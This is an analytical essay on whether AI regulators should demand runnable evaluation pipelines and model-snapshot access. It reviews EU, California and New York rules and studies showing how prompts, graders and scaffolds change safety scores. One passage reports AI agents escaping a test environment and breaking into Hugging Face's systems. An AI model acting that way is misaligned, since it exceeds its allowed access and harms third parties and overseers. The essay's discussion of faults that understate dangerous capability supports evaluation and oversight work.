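# Should regulators require runnable evaluation code with AI safety submissions?

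## What a runnable submission is and what it is meant to change

A runnable submission is a package of test code, data, software environment, logs and instructions that an AI developer gives a regulator, so that the regulator can run the developer's safety tests as well as read about them. Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and report the results to public authorities. Companies that have signed the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) send a Model Report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Readers of such a report can rarely rerun a test or find out how much the score would change if the testers had made one different choice.

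Current rules leave most of those choices to the companies. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds the same pattern in the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards body. In both, the authorities explain why developers must evaluate their systems but let industry decide how. Asking for the code would let a regulator examine those choices without designing every test itself.

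### One claim, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model scored 20% on a dangerous-capability test, below the developer's threshold of 30%. The test has 100 tasks. In each one, the model gets a single attempt to break into a practice computer system and find a secret string of characters. It succeeded in 20 of the tasks.

A test like this is an *evaluation*, which examines what an AI model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because its safeguards stop it. A language model on its own only produces text, so to break into anything it needs a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent. A *trajectory* is the full record of the model's steps, tool calls and outputs in one task. A *grader* then marks the attempt. Here the grader is a short program that compares strings, but in other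 evaluations it may be a person or another AI model. The testers will also have done some *elicitation*, which means using better prompts, more tools, extra training or more computation to bring out the most the model can do.

The *evaluation pipeline* is everything that turns a model and a set of tasks into a score: the data, prompts, inference settings (such as how long the model may reason), marking and averaging. The *harness* is the software that runs the pipeline. Because developers keep updating their models, a rerun also needs a *model snapshot*, a fixed version of the model, with its settings and safeguards, that someone can query again later.

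A reader who has only the written report can check whether the company set its threshold before the test and whether 100 tasks are enough. They are enough to deal with luck. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 100, or four percentage points, and the threshold is two and a half standard errors away. But this calculation assumes that the test works. A low score on a dangerous-capability test suggests that the model is safer, and many pipeline faults lower the score. A confusing prompt or a missing tool, for example, makes the model look safer than it is. Some faults raise the score instead, as when a model finds a solution file left in the test environment. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries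 and the EU), warns that testers who neglect elicitation may badly misjudge what a model can do.

Now suppose the company also sends the logs of all 100 trajectories. In five of them, the model found the secret string but typed a full stop after it, and the grader recorded a failure because it accepts only exact matches. *Re-scoring*, which means grading the stored outputs again without querying the model, raises the result to 25%. In another twelve, the scaffold cut the model off after 30 tool calls while it still seemed to be making progress, and the logs can't show what it would have done next.

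Researchers do re-score past evaluations, and they often need more than logs. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), an independent study, took software fixes that had officially passed in public leaderboard runs and re-ran them against the benchmark's own tests in containers with no network connection. This required no AI model, but it did require the test programs and the software images they run in. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider that served it, the exact code version and all the settings alongside the logs, since otherwise nobody may be able to interpret the logs later.

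The regulator needs both a runnable package and access to the model to find out what the model would have done at call 31. The regulator raises the cap to 100 calls and queries the same snapshot again, which is called *re-generation*. The model now solves eight of the twelve tasks, which raises its score to 33%, over the threshold. A careful regulator would also rerun those twelve tasks under the old cap, because the model might solve one or two of them just by trying again.

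Nobody in this example lied, since the 20% was accurate under a strict grader and a cap of 30 calls. The example's numbers were chosen to turn out badly for the company. With other numbers, the score would have stayed near 25%, and the regulator would have had a better reason to accept the claim than any written report could give.

### Repeating, reproducing and varying

People use the word "rerun" loosely for several activities, and these catch different mistakes.

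To *repeat* a result is to run the same code on the same snapshot and check whether it gives the same number. This catches reporting errors, such as a figure from an older version of the model or the lowest of five runs presented as the only one. An exact match is too much to expect. The International Network points out that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness from a model's answers, because of factors such as how a provider batches its queries. In the invented example, chance alone could give a repeat a standard deviation of up to four points. A repeat also reproduces any fault in the code, such as a grader that rejects full stops.

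*Reproducing* a result means writing new code from a description of the test and checking whether it leads to the same conclusion. New code is unlikely to contain the old code's bugs, but writing it takes far more work than rerunning the old code. If the two scores differ, someone also has to find out which program is wrong, which is hard without seeing both.

To *vary* a result is to change one choice on purpose, such as the cap on tool calls, and see how the score changes. For a claim about a threshold, this probably provides most of a runnable package's value. The regulator wants to know whether the score stays on the same side of the threshold under other reasonable choices, and repeating the same run can't show that, however many times it is done. Such a *variation test* may mean editing one setting if the regulator has the developer's harness, but otherwise the regulator has to build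 the evaluation from scratch first.

A rule that required "reproducible" results without defining the word could mean either that the regulator receives the code or that it must write its own. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the computing society ACM, defines three related terms. "Repeatability" means that researchers get the same result when they rerun their own work, "reproducibility" means that an independent group gets it with the original materials, and "replicability" means that an independent group gets it with materials it built itself. Until 2020 ACM used the last two terms the other way round, and it announced the swap in *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* is consistent with ACM's present usage. It ties "reproducibility" to the same data and code, and lists secure release of the code to the AI Office as one of several ways to show it.

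### What the proposal asks for

Under the proposal, a developer that relies on an evaluation result in a safety submission must give the regulator the documented, executable pipeline that produced the result and a way to query the model snapshot that the pipeline tested.

The developer gives the code to the regulator but need not share it with anyone else. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, can stay on the developer's servers while the regulator sends queries. The duty covers only the results that the developer relies on, not every experiment its staff ran. A successful rerun supports the score, but concluding from a score of 20% that the model is safe to release requires a separate argument.

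Access to the model is easy to leave out of such a rule, and without it the package is of little use beyond re-scoring. A similar lack of access has already hampered an investigation. In July and August 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the company's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers could not query the model involved. They could study what the agents had done, but they could not put the same model back into the same situation with one thing changed.

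How much access is enough depends on what the regulator wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits while varying how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large an analysis model it could train. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to internals for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, but access to internals was decisive for catching a developer that passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The classifiers were small and trained for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to a frontier model. Still, a regulator with only query access and a decent computing budget could rerun a lot, provided it can trust that the answers come from the right snapshot.

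### Four versions of the requirement

The mildest version requires the developer to keep the code, environment and logs for a set number of years. This costs little and keeps the evidence usable. Without the saved environment, a harness that ran last spring may fail today because a library it depends on has changed. The requirement must also cover the model. If a company keeps its code for ten years but deletes the model snapshot after one, the old outputs can still be re-scored, but the evaluation can't be rerun on the same model.

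A regulator could also have the right to receive the package *on request*, when something in a report looks odd or after an incident. Most packages would then never leave the company, which would save both sides a lot of work. But the regulator would have to know when to ask, and in the invented example, nothing in the written report would have drawn attention to the cap on tool calls. Requesting some packages at random would help with this problem.

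If developers must *file* the package with every submission, the regulator can run the tests before it decides, and developers have to get the package working while the people who wrote the code still remember how it works. But sensitive test material is then stored in one more place that a thief might attack, and the regulator may not have the staff to open most of the packages it receives.

Finally, regulators could require the developer to *publish* everything. For harmless tests that is the best outcome, since anyone can then check the work. But a model whose training data includes the published questions may score higher than its abilities warrant, and a test of weapons knowledge can also teach people about weapons. Publication also does not guarantee that anybody checks. Anthropic's safety framework promised public release of key evaluation materials with sensitive information removed,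 but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 50% on replication by third parties, because nothing in the framework required anyone to replicate the results. Some options fall between filing and publishing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting evaluations, lists offline execution, representative samples and controlled access for developers who cannot release everything.

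### Who holds which view

Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this mandate for AI regulators. The closest published proposal, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), would have a machine-learning conference, rather than a regulator, require rerunnable evidence from its authors. The closest equivalent in European policy is the option in the Code of Practice.

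A larger group wants independent tests rather than reruns of the developer's pipeline, because a faithful rerun can't correct a company's poor choice of test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". The advocacy group Future of Life Institute, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), backs a draft EU rule that would give the Commission's evaluators access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything a provider's own employees can reach. Charnock and colleagues would place evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, an arrangement that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*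 (2026) asks how to ensure that the promised access yields useful results. The disagreement with people who want rerunnable evidence is narrower than it sounds, because Brundage and colleagues also want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible, and an auditor who designs a new test may well start from the developer's old one.

Developers cite trade secrets and privacy when they resist giving auditors access, according to Goyal and colleagues. Their concern about leaks has a basis, because outsiders with ordinary query access can work out features of a model's design, extract some of its training data and train rival models on its outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

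Those objections concern access to models and the publication of findings, and it is less clear how far they apply to test code that a regulator keeps confidential. A harness reveals much less than the weights would about how a company built its model, but its elicitation methods may be exactly what a competitor would like to see. The other complaint is about the burden on staff. Charnock and colleagues count staff time, and the work it displaces, among the burdens of hosting evaluators. Preparing code that outsiders can run also takes staff time, because an engineer has to document what colleagues already know and remove links to internal systems.

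## What current law asks developers to hand over

Neither the EU nor California nor New York routinely requires AI developers to submit the code behind their safety tests. The EU comes closest, since companies that sign its Code of Practice promise reproducible evaluations, and the European Commission can demand much more than a report if it examines a model. A New York law signed in December 2025 required developers to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, but the state repealed that clause just over three months later.

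### What signatories of the EU Code promise, and what they send

The Code's rules on testing are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that those duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

Appendix 3.1 commits signatories to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is accurate within the test, externally valid if it is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, and reproducible if the same data and code give a consistent result. The commitment applies to the full risk assessment that a company must finish before it puts a model on the market, but not to quicker checks during development.

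The chapter's glossary lists several ways a signatory can show reproducibility. It can have independent experts review or reproduce its results. It can securely release "adequate amounts" of its evaluation data and code to the AI Office, along with the documentation, computing environment and elicitation techniques. It can also use public tools, technical standards and APIs, the interfaces through which outside software queries a model. The second option is nearly a runnable submission, lacking only the model snapshot. But the drafters gave these as examples joined by "and/or", so a company may choose whichever it prefers.

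Relying on public tools is probably the cheapest choice, but it is also the least informative. Even if the company in the invented example had run its 100 hacking tasks in a well-known public harness, the cap of 30 tool calls and the grader's penalty for full stops would have been in its own settings and grading script, which outsiders would not have seen.

Defining reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same code implies that working code must exist. A company whose evaluation code no longer runs can hardly claim that others could repeat its results. Signatories therefore seem to have a duty to keep their pipelines working, at least for a while, even if they never send them to anyone.

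The Code also addresses the kinds of fault in the example. It lists rerunning an evaluation with individual parts changed, which is effectively a variation test, as one way to show internal validity. Under Appendix 3.2, elicitation has to match what realistic misusers could manage, so a cap of 30 tool calls might breach the Code if an attacker would allow 100. Appendix 3.4 requires companies to pay for engineers who look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. But the developer does all of this work, and the AI Office has to judge from the Model Report whether it was done well.

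Measure 7.3 requires signatories to include in that report all evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's systemic risks. They must describe how they ran each evaluation, which tasks it used, how they scored it and how they elicited the model's abilities. They also compare the scores with human baselines, where these exist, and across model versions and test settings. A conscientious company would disclose the cap on tool calls, but a reader would still have to guess how much the cap affected the scores.

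The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any trajectories that materially affect the understanding of a risk. Five samples can easily miss a problem. In the example, twelve of the 100 attempts ended at the cap, and a random draw of five would contain none of them about 52% of the time. It would miss all five attempts that failed because of a full stop about 77% of the time. A reader who found one truncated attempt would still have little idea whether there were two or forty.

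The AI Office can ask for more, however, and the company must then supply "a sufficiently large number" of random samples. A random set of thirty would miss all twelve truncated attempts only about 1% of the time. If the company sent all 100, the AI Office's staff could re-score the whole test themselves, because comparing strings takes no special software. This right to more samples probably does more than anything else in the Code to let a regulator check a score without a new run.

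Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office therefore has no guaranteed time to test anything before release. A company acting in good faith may take another 15 business days if it first sends an interim report, which must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. The company may leave the evaluation documentation for the full report.

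Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and to make it available to the AI Office on request. They must keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessment too. The rule covers descriptions and does not mention the harness, the full logs or the model snapshot. Elsewhere in the chapter, the security duties for a model's weights end once a company has published or "securely deleted" them, so the drafters evidently expected some companies to delete old models.

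The Code gives model access mainly to outside evaluators. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable. These evaluators get access suited to their work, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They run their own evaluations, and the Code does not require them to rerun the company's. Signatories pass the evaluators' available reports on to the AI Office.

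### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. Its Annex XI specifies the technical documentation they must draw up. For the most advanced models, this includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, with the criteria and metrics. Like Measure 7.3, Annex XI requires a description of the tests, but it does not list evaluation code.

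The Commission can also use its investigative powers under Article 91 to ask a company for that documentation or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the company complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, lets the AI Office test a model directly after consulting the board of member-state representatives that advises on the Act. The Office can do this to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before requesting access, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing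 and safeguards.

The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. It finalises the draft that the Future of Life Institute supported, and Article 2 still allows broad access to weights, infrastructure and anything employees can access. The list also includes API access, internal access, source code, and access to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model.

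Several details would help with a rerun. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, which matter when an evaluator wants to run 100 long tasks several times. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can have it switch off logging that would track the evaluators' activity. Every decision requesting access has to specify the components and conditions, so the Commission could presumably name the exact snapshot that the company tested in the spring, though this would help only if the company still had it.

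### Does "source code" include the test code?

The wording of Article 92 suggests that the Commission's power to request source code does not cover evaluation code. The Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which treats source code as a way to access the model. Article 2 of the regulation also focuses on the model. Its title refers to access to models, and its last paragraph refers to "all the elements" of the model concerned. Neither article defines "source code", and a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that an evaluation harness is not an element of a model, just as a crash-test rig is not part of a car.

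The Commission would have some good replies. One purpose of Article 92 is to check compliance, and the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, so the test code is directly relevant. The regulation's list of forms of access is open-ended. The regulation also allows for employee-level access, and an employee on the evaluation team can open the harness. It would be strange if the Commission could obtain the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, but not a grading script.

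Still, the narrow reading fits the words better, because Article 92 lets the Commission run its own evaluation, which it can do without seeing how the company ran its tests. The clause on employee access may make the question less important in practice, since evaluators working inside the company's systems could come across the harness anyway, but a regulator planning to rerun a company's tests would be unwise to depend on that.

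Article 91 is the clearer route because it covers information about compliance, and test code is information about how the company evaluated its model. The case for requesting it is strongest against a company that has signed the Code, because that company has promised reproducible evaluations and would find it awkward to argue that the test code isn't needed to check the promise. The company would have a better defence if an independent laboratory had already reproduced the results, since the Commission could then check the promise without the test code.

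A request under Article 91 could also leave the AI Office with code it can't run. A company might send its complete, genuine test code, but that code might run only on the company's own computing cluster, with passwords and internal services that the AI Office doesn't have. This response is arguably not incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Article 91 obliges companies to supply information, and it is doubtful that this includes making a program run on somebody else's machines.

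To rerun a test and vary it, the AI Office would probably need Article 91 for the pipeline and Article 92 for the model. Together, the two articles give the EU most of the legal means for the on-request version of the proposal. However, the powers have applied for only a few months, so their limits are unsettled.

### A power to demand and a duty to file

Any on-request system depends on the regulator knowing when to ask, and the EU's procedure also requires the Commission to identify the code and model version it wants and justify the request. If the Commission asks in November about a test that a company ran in March, the company may have already changed the harness or deleted the model snapshot. A package filed with the Model Report would at least have preserved the code.

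The Commission can use its power to request material that nobody would think to put on a filing list, such as internal messages about why the team chose a cap of 30 calls. The power may also change how companies behave even when it isn't used, since a cautious legal department will want engineers to keep their harnesses in case a request arrives. It is hard to know from outside how much this happens. A rule requiring companies to retain the code and the snapshot would make the Commission's existing powers considerably more useful.

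### California and New York

Lawmakers in California and New York focused less on access and, for a time, more on records that an outsider could use to repeat a test.

California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol detailed enough for a third party to check whether they had followed it. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, developers would have had to keep their tests and results for as long as the model was available plus five years. New York's later clause on replication has the same retention period, and its wording also appears to come from SB 1047.

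A year later California enacted a milder law, *SB 53*. Every developer of a frontier model, broadly one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, must publish a transparency report when releasing it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the report's basic contents, such as release date, forms of output and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and assess such risks. They must also summarise the assessments and their results in the transparency report, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

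A summary can be very short. In the example, "the model scored 20% on our cyber test, below our threshold of 30%" might be enough for that one result. The large companies publish much longer reports, but a regulator in California would learn about the cap on tool calls only if the company chose to mention it.

New York went further at first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to record its specific tests and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep that record for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Violations of this and the act's other main duties carried penalties of up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that.

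The clause applied only "as and when reasonably possible". It concerned the test procedure, so a developer could comply by describing the test well enough for someone else to rebuild it. For an agent test with a scaffold, dozens of settings and a custom grader, keeping the code would probably be easier than writing such a detailed description. The act didn't require developers to give the record to anyone. It gave the attorney general a right to see the safety protocol on request, but no such right to the test records.

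Even so, this was the closest that either state came to making evidence rerunnable. Hochul had agreed with legislators to change the act after signing it. The resulting amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), replaces the entire article and drops the replication clause. The new article instead requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. It also lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

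According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which works out to 19 March. The replication clause therefore seems to have been in force for about eight days before the amendment delayed the whole law until 1 January 2027. Probably no developer changed its record-keeping in that time.

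Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the change was meant to bring New York into line with California. There is a reasonable case for that, since a company that faces nearly identical duties in both states can prepare one report for both, and a replication rule in New York alone might have led to arguments over what counts as sufficient detail. The drawback is that neither state now requires developers to preserve the evidence behind their summaries. The new article does require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, but this doesn't cover logs and code that were never in the document.

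New York's amended law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to write rules. The office may consider additional reporting requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The law's examples are modest, such as information after an incident or copies of companies' safety frameworks, but the list is not exhaustive. A rule requiring developers to submit test records looks possible. Whether the office could demand a working program is less clear, because its power, like the Commission's under Article 91, is over "information".

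The table shows what current law requires for each kind of evidence. The first New York row shows the act as Hochul signed it, and the second shows the version that applies from January 2027.

| Legal text | Description of tests | Sample outputs | Records to keep | Evaluation code | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Detailed, sent to the AI Office | At least five per relevant evaluation, more on request | Detailed descriptions, for ten years after release | One optional way to show reproducibility | For independent evaluators |
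| EU AI Act and Regulation 2026/1755 | Detailed, on request | On request, if needed to assess compliance | Technical documentation | Probably on request, under Article 91 | On request, under Article 92 |
| California, SB 53 | Published summaries from large developers | No requirement | Full versions of redacted documents, for five years | No requirement | No requirement |
| New York, December 2025 | Testing procedure in a published protocol, with redactions | No requirement | Test records detailed enough to replicate the procedure, for the model's time in use plus five years | Not mentioned, though keeping it would help to comply | No requirement |
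| New York, from January 2027 | Published summaries from large developers | No requirement | Full versions of redacted documents, for five years | No requirement | No requirement |

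## How prompts and test software change a safety score

If regulators require only a description of a test, they often can't tell what the score means, because two competent teams can follow the same description, give the same questions to the same model and get different scores. Much of the difference comes from small decisions in the software that presents the questions and calculates the score.

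### The steps behind a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write these steps as functions nested inside one another:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The steps in the formula run from the inside out. *D* is the data, which consists of the questions and the answers that count as correct. *P* is the prompt step, which turns each question into the exact text the model receives, including instructions and any worked examples. *I* is inference, in which the model *m* responds to that text under settings such as a maximum length. *E* is extraction and scoring, which finds the model's answer in its response and marks it. *A* is aggregation, which combines the marks into the score *S*.

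In the invented hacking test, the secret strings belong to D, the cap of 30 tool calls to I, and the grader that rejected full stops to E. The term a choice belongs to determines what a regulator needs to test it. A regulator can test a change to E or A by re-scoring the existing outputs, but has to generate new outputs to test a change to P or I.

Each step also works only with the previous step's output. If a length limit cuts off a model's response just before the right answer, the grader records a zero, as it would for a model that could not answer the question.

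### One set of answers, three scores

Suppose a developer asks a model 200 questions about hacking techniques and promises stronger safeguards if the model scores 65% or more. An extractor, the program that picks the answer out of each response, looks for the word "Answer" followed by a letter. It finds an answer in 170 responses, and 120 are correct. In the other 30, the model explained its choice in a sentence without giving the letter in that form. A person who reads those 30 finds that 20 are correct.

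If unreadable responses count as wrong, the score is 120 out of 200, or 60%. If the developer leaves them out, it is 120 out of 170, or 70.6%. If someone reads and grades them, it is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The model stays under the threshold only with the ordinary rule of counting unreadable responses as wrong.

Leaving out the unreadable responses assumes that the model did as well on them as on the rest. That is nearly true here, since 70.6% of 30 is about 21 and the actual number is 20, but it can be badly wrong. In one task that Berriche and colleagues examined, Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable responses to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's rule gave it 100%, while counting all the questions gave it 0.2%. Neither score is a good measure of the model, which scored 70.9% after the researchers changed the prompt and the method of reading answers.

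A reader who saw only "60% accuracy" in the developer's report would have no reason to doubt it. If the report also gave the number of unreadable responses, the reader could work out that the real figure is between 60% and 75%, so the claim that it is under 65% might be false. Someone has to look at the 30 unreadable responses to find out whether the claim is true.

### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

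Berriche and colleagues looked for such problems in eight public cybersecurity benchmarks containing 48,662 questions across 23 tasks. They tested ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models with downloadable weights and four that specialise in cybersecurity. For each benchmark, they reconstructed the pipeline once from its documentation and once from its released code, and noted where the two differed. Where they could, they then changed one setting, held the others fixed and measured the effect.

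They found 15 recurring failure modes, defined as features of a test procedure that can change a score without any change in the model. Each benchmark had at least two.

The released code for one benchmark, RedSage-Bench, used a line break as its stop sequence, a string that makes the server stop generating text. Qwen3.6 reasons in writing before it answers, and its reasoning contained a line break, so every response ended before the answer began and the model scored 0%. It scored 85.9% when the researchers removed the stop sequence, let the model generate enough text to finish, and stripped out the reasoning before marking.

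Another benchmark, SecEval, limited the model's answer to five tokens (word fragments). The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16 tokens and returned an error message for all 2,189 requests. The evaluation script treated the error messages as answers, searched them for the letters A to D, and gave the model a score of 0.3% for accidental matches. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

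The CyberMetric prompt asked for an answer in the form "ANSWER: X", and four of the ten models mishandled the placeholder. Gemma-4 mostly copied it out, including the letter X, and the cybersecurity model Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions. The marking method also caused large differences. Primus-Merged, another specialised model, scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench when its responses had to match the answer exactly and 80% when the same responses only had to begin with the right letter.

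Scores can differ without anyone having made a mistake. A tester can let a model write its answer to a multiple-choice question, or can check which option the model assigns the highest probability. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when it wrote its answers and 86.6% by probability. Qwen3.6 did better when it wrote its answers, scoring 85.9% compared with 59.2% by probability. The researchers decline to call either method better, which seems right, though chatbot users mostly care about what the chatbot writes.

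Berriche and colleagues then built a common harness, which standardised nine settings wherever the benchmark's purpose allowed it. Nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight. On a benchmark of 100 computer-security questions, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, meaning that models ranked high before tended to rank low afterwards. Chance in the selection of questions does not explain these shifts. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

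The average score rose on every benchmark, by 1 to 33 percentage points. The old pipelines had therefore mostly made the models look less capable, and on a test of dangerous knowledge, a less capable model looks safer.

The audit has limits, and its headline numbers are easy to misread. The stop-sequence and token-limit faults each affected one model out of ten. So did a mismatch between the sampling settings in CyberMetric's paper and its code, which changed Primus-Merged's score by 40 points but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 0.2 points. Several typical effects were small. Among affected models, the median difference was 1.3 points between extraction rules and 2.8 points between written answers and probabilities. Switching among three prompt styles on one task gave a median spread of 7 points. Other medians were large, including 81 points for the four models affected by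 the placeholder.

The common harness also involves choices, as the researchers acknowledge. It uses GPT-5.4 to mark the answers, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts it checked. The researchers did not measure how much scores vary when a model answers the same questions again. The tests are question-and-answer tests from public releases, not the internal tests on which developers base their safety claims.

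Regulators should probably worry more about small faults than about an 86-point one. A developer whose best model scores 0% on an easy test will notice and look for the bug. A fault that lowers a model's score from 68% to 61% is much more likely to go unnoticed, especially when the threshold is 65% and the whole team was hoping for a low score.

The researchers also measured the effect of new prompts and inference settings separately from the effect of new extraction rules. On five of the eight benchmarks, the new prompts and settings changed the models' ranking more than the new extraction rules did. This matters for what a submission would have to include, because a regulator with stored responses but no access to the model could have tested only the extraction rules.

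### Prompt wording, then and now

Concern about prompts goes back to weaker models. In 2023 Hugging Face compared three programs for running MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 64% with two of them and 49% with the third. The programs worded the prompts slightly differently and decided differently which option the model had picked. That year Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that trivial formatting changes, such as in spacing and punctuation, could change one Llama 2 model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that handle images and video, cites a 2024 result in which formatting alone changed scores by up to 40%.

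Some of that sensitivity seems to have come from how the answers were marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rigid answer-matching with grading by another language model. Under rigid matching, the rankings of four open models changed considerably from prompt to prompt, with an average correlation of 0.31. With a model as the grader, the correlation rose to 0.92. A new prompt had often led the models to give the same answer in a different form, which the matching program failed to recognise, so a fault in E looked like a weakness in m.

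Current models' scores also change less when the prompt changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, found that four popular programs each used a different prompt for GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions. When it varied the prompt and sampling temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. That is weak evidence of no effect, because with 198 questions the standard error of a single score is about three points. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) offers a stronger test, with 1,037 questions from the American law-school entrance exam. The leading models scored 97% to 99% whether they received no special prompt, an instruction to act as an expert or a strict answer format. Statistical tests showed that any differences between these conditions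 were negligible for the leading models, but could not show this for the small models.

So a regulator probably need not worry much about the exact wording of a question to a strong reasoning model, but whether the question comes with a list of possible answers can change the score considerably. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran about 60,000 evaluations of six leading models on tests of safety-related behaviour, such as social bias and flattery. A follow-up experiment gave five models the same questions with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, models scored 19.6 points better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and 4.8 points better on a bias test. They scored 9.2 points worse on MMLU, which Gringras included as a test of ability.

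Part of these gaps may come from the grading, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the free-form ones. Gringras accepts this and says the numbers compare whole test procedures, not the models' underlying safety. A regulator that wants to know whether a model flatters its users would still get very different answers from the two procedures. Elsewhere in the study, a simpler grader that detects refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings.

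The study also shows how software can change a question without anyone intending it. Gringras put the models inside three scaffolds, two of which lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which lowered it by 7.3 points, divides a question into parts, sends the parts to separate copies of the model and combines their replies. It had dropped the list of possible answers from most of the parts, so the copies were answering open questions while the test still looked like a multiple-choice one. The effect of this scaffold varied widely between models. On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

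### Agent tests have more settings

In an agent test, the inner steps of the formula repeat many times. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, runs the tool call the model returns, adds the result to the next prompt, and continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit. An early difference, such as a tool that returns a confusing error message, can affect every later step.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested three scaffolds on five models from three companies. GAIA consists of assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting, another made a written plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points and GPT-5.5's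 by 6 points. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

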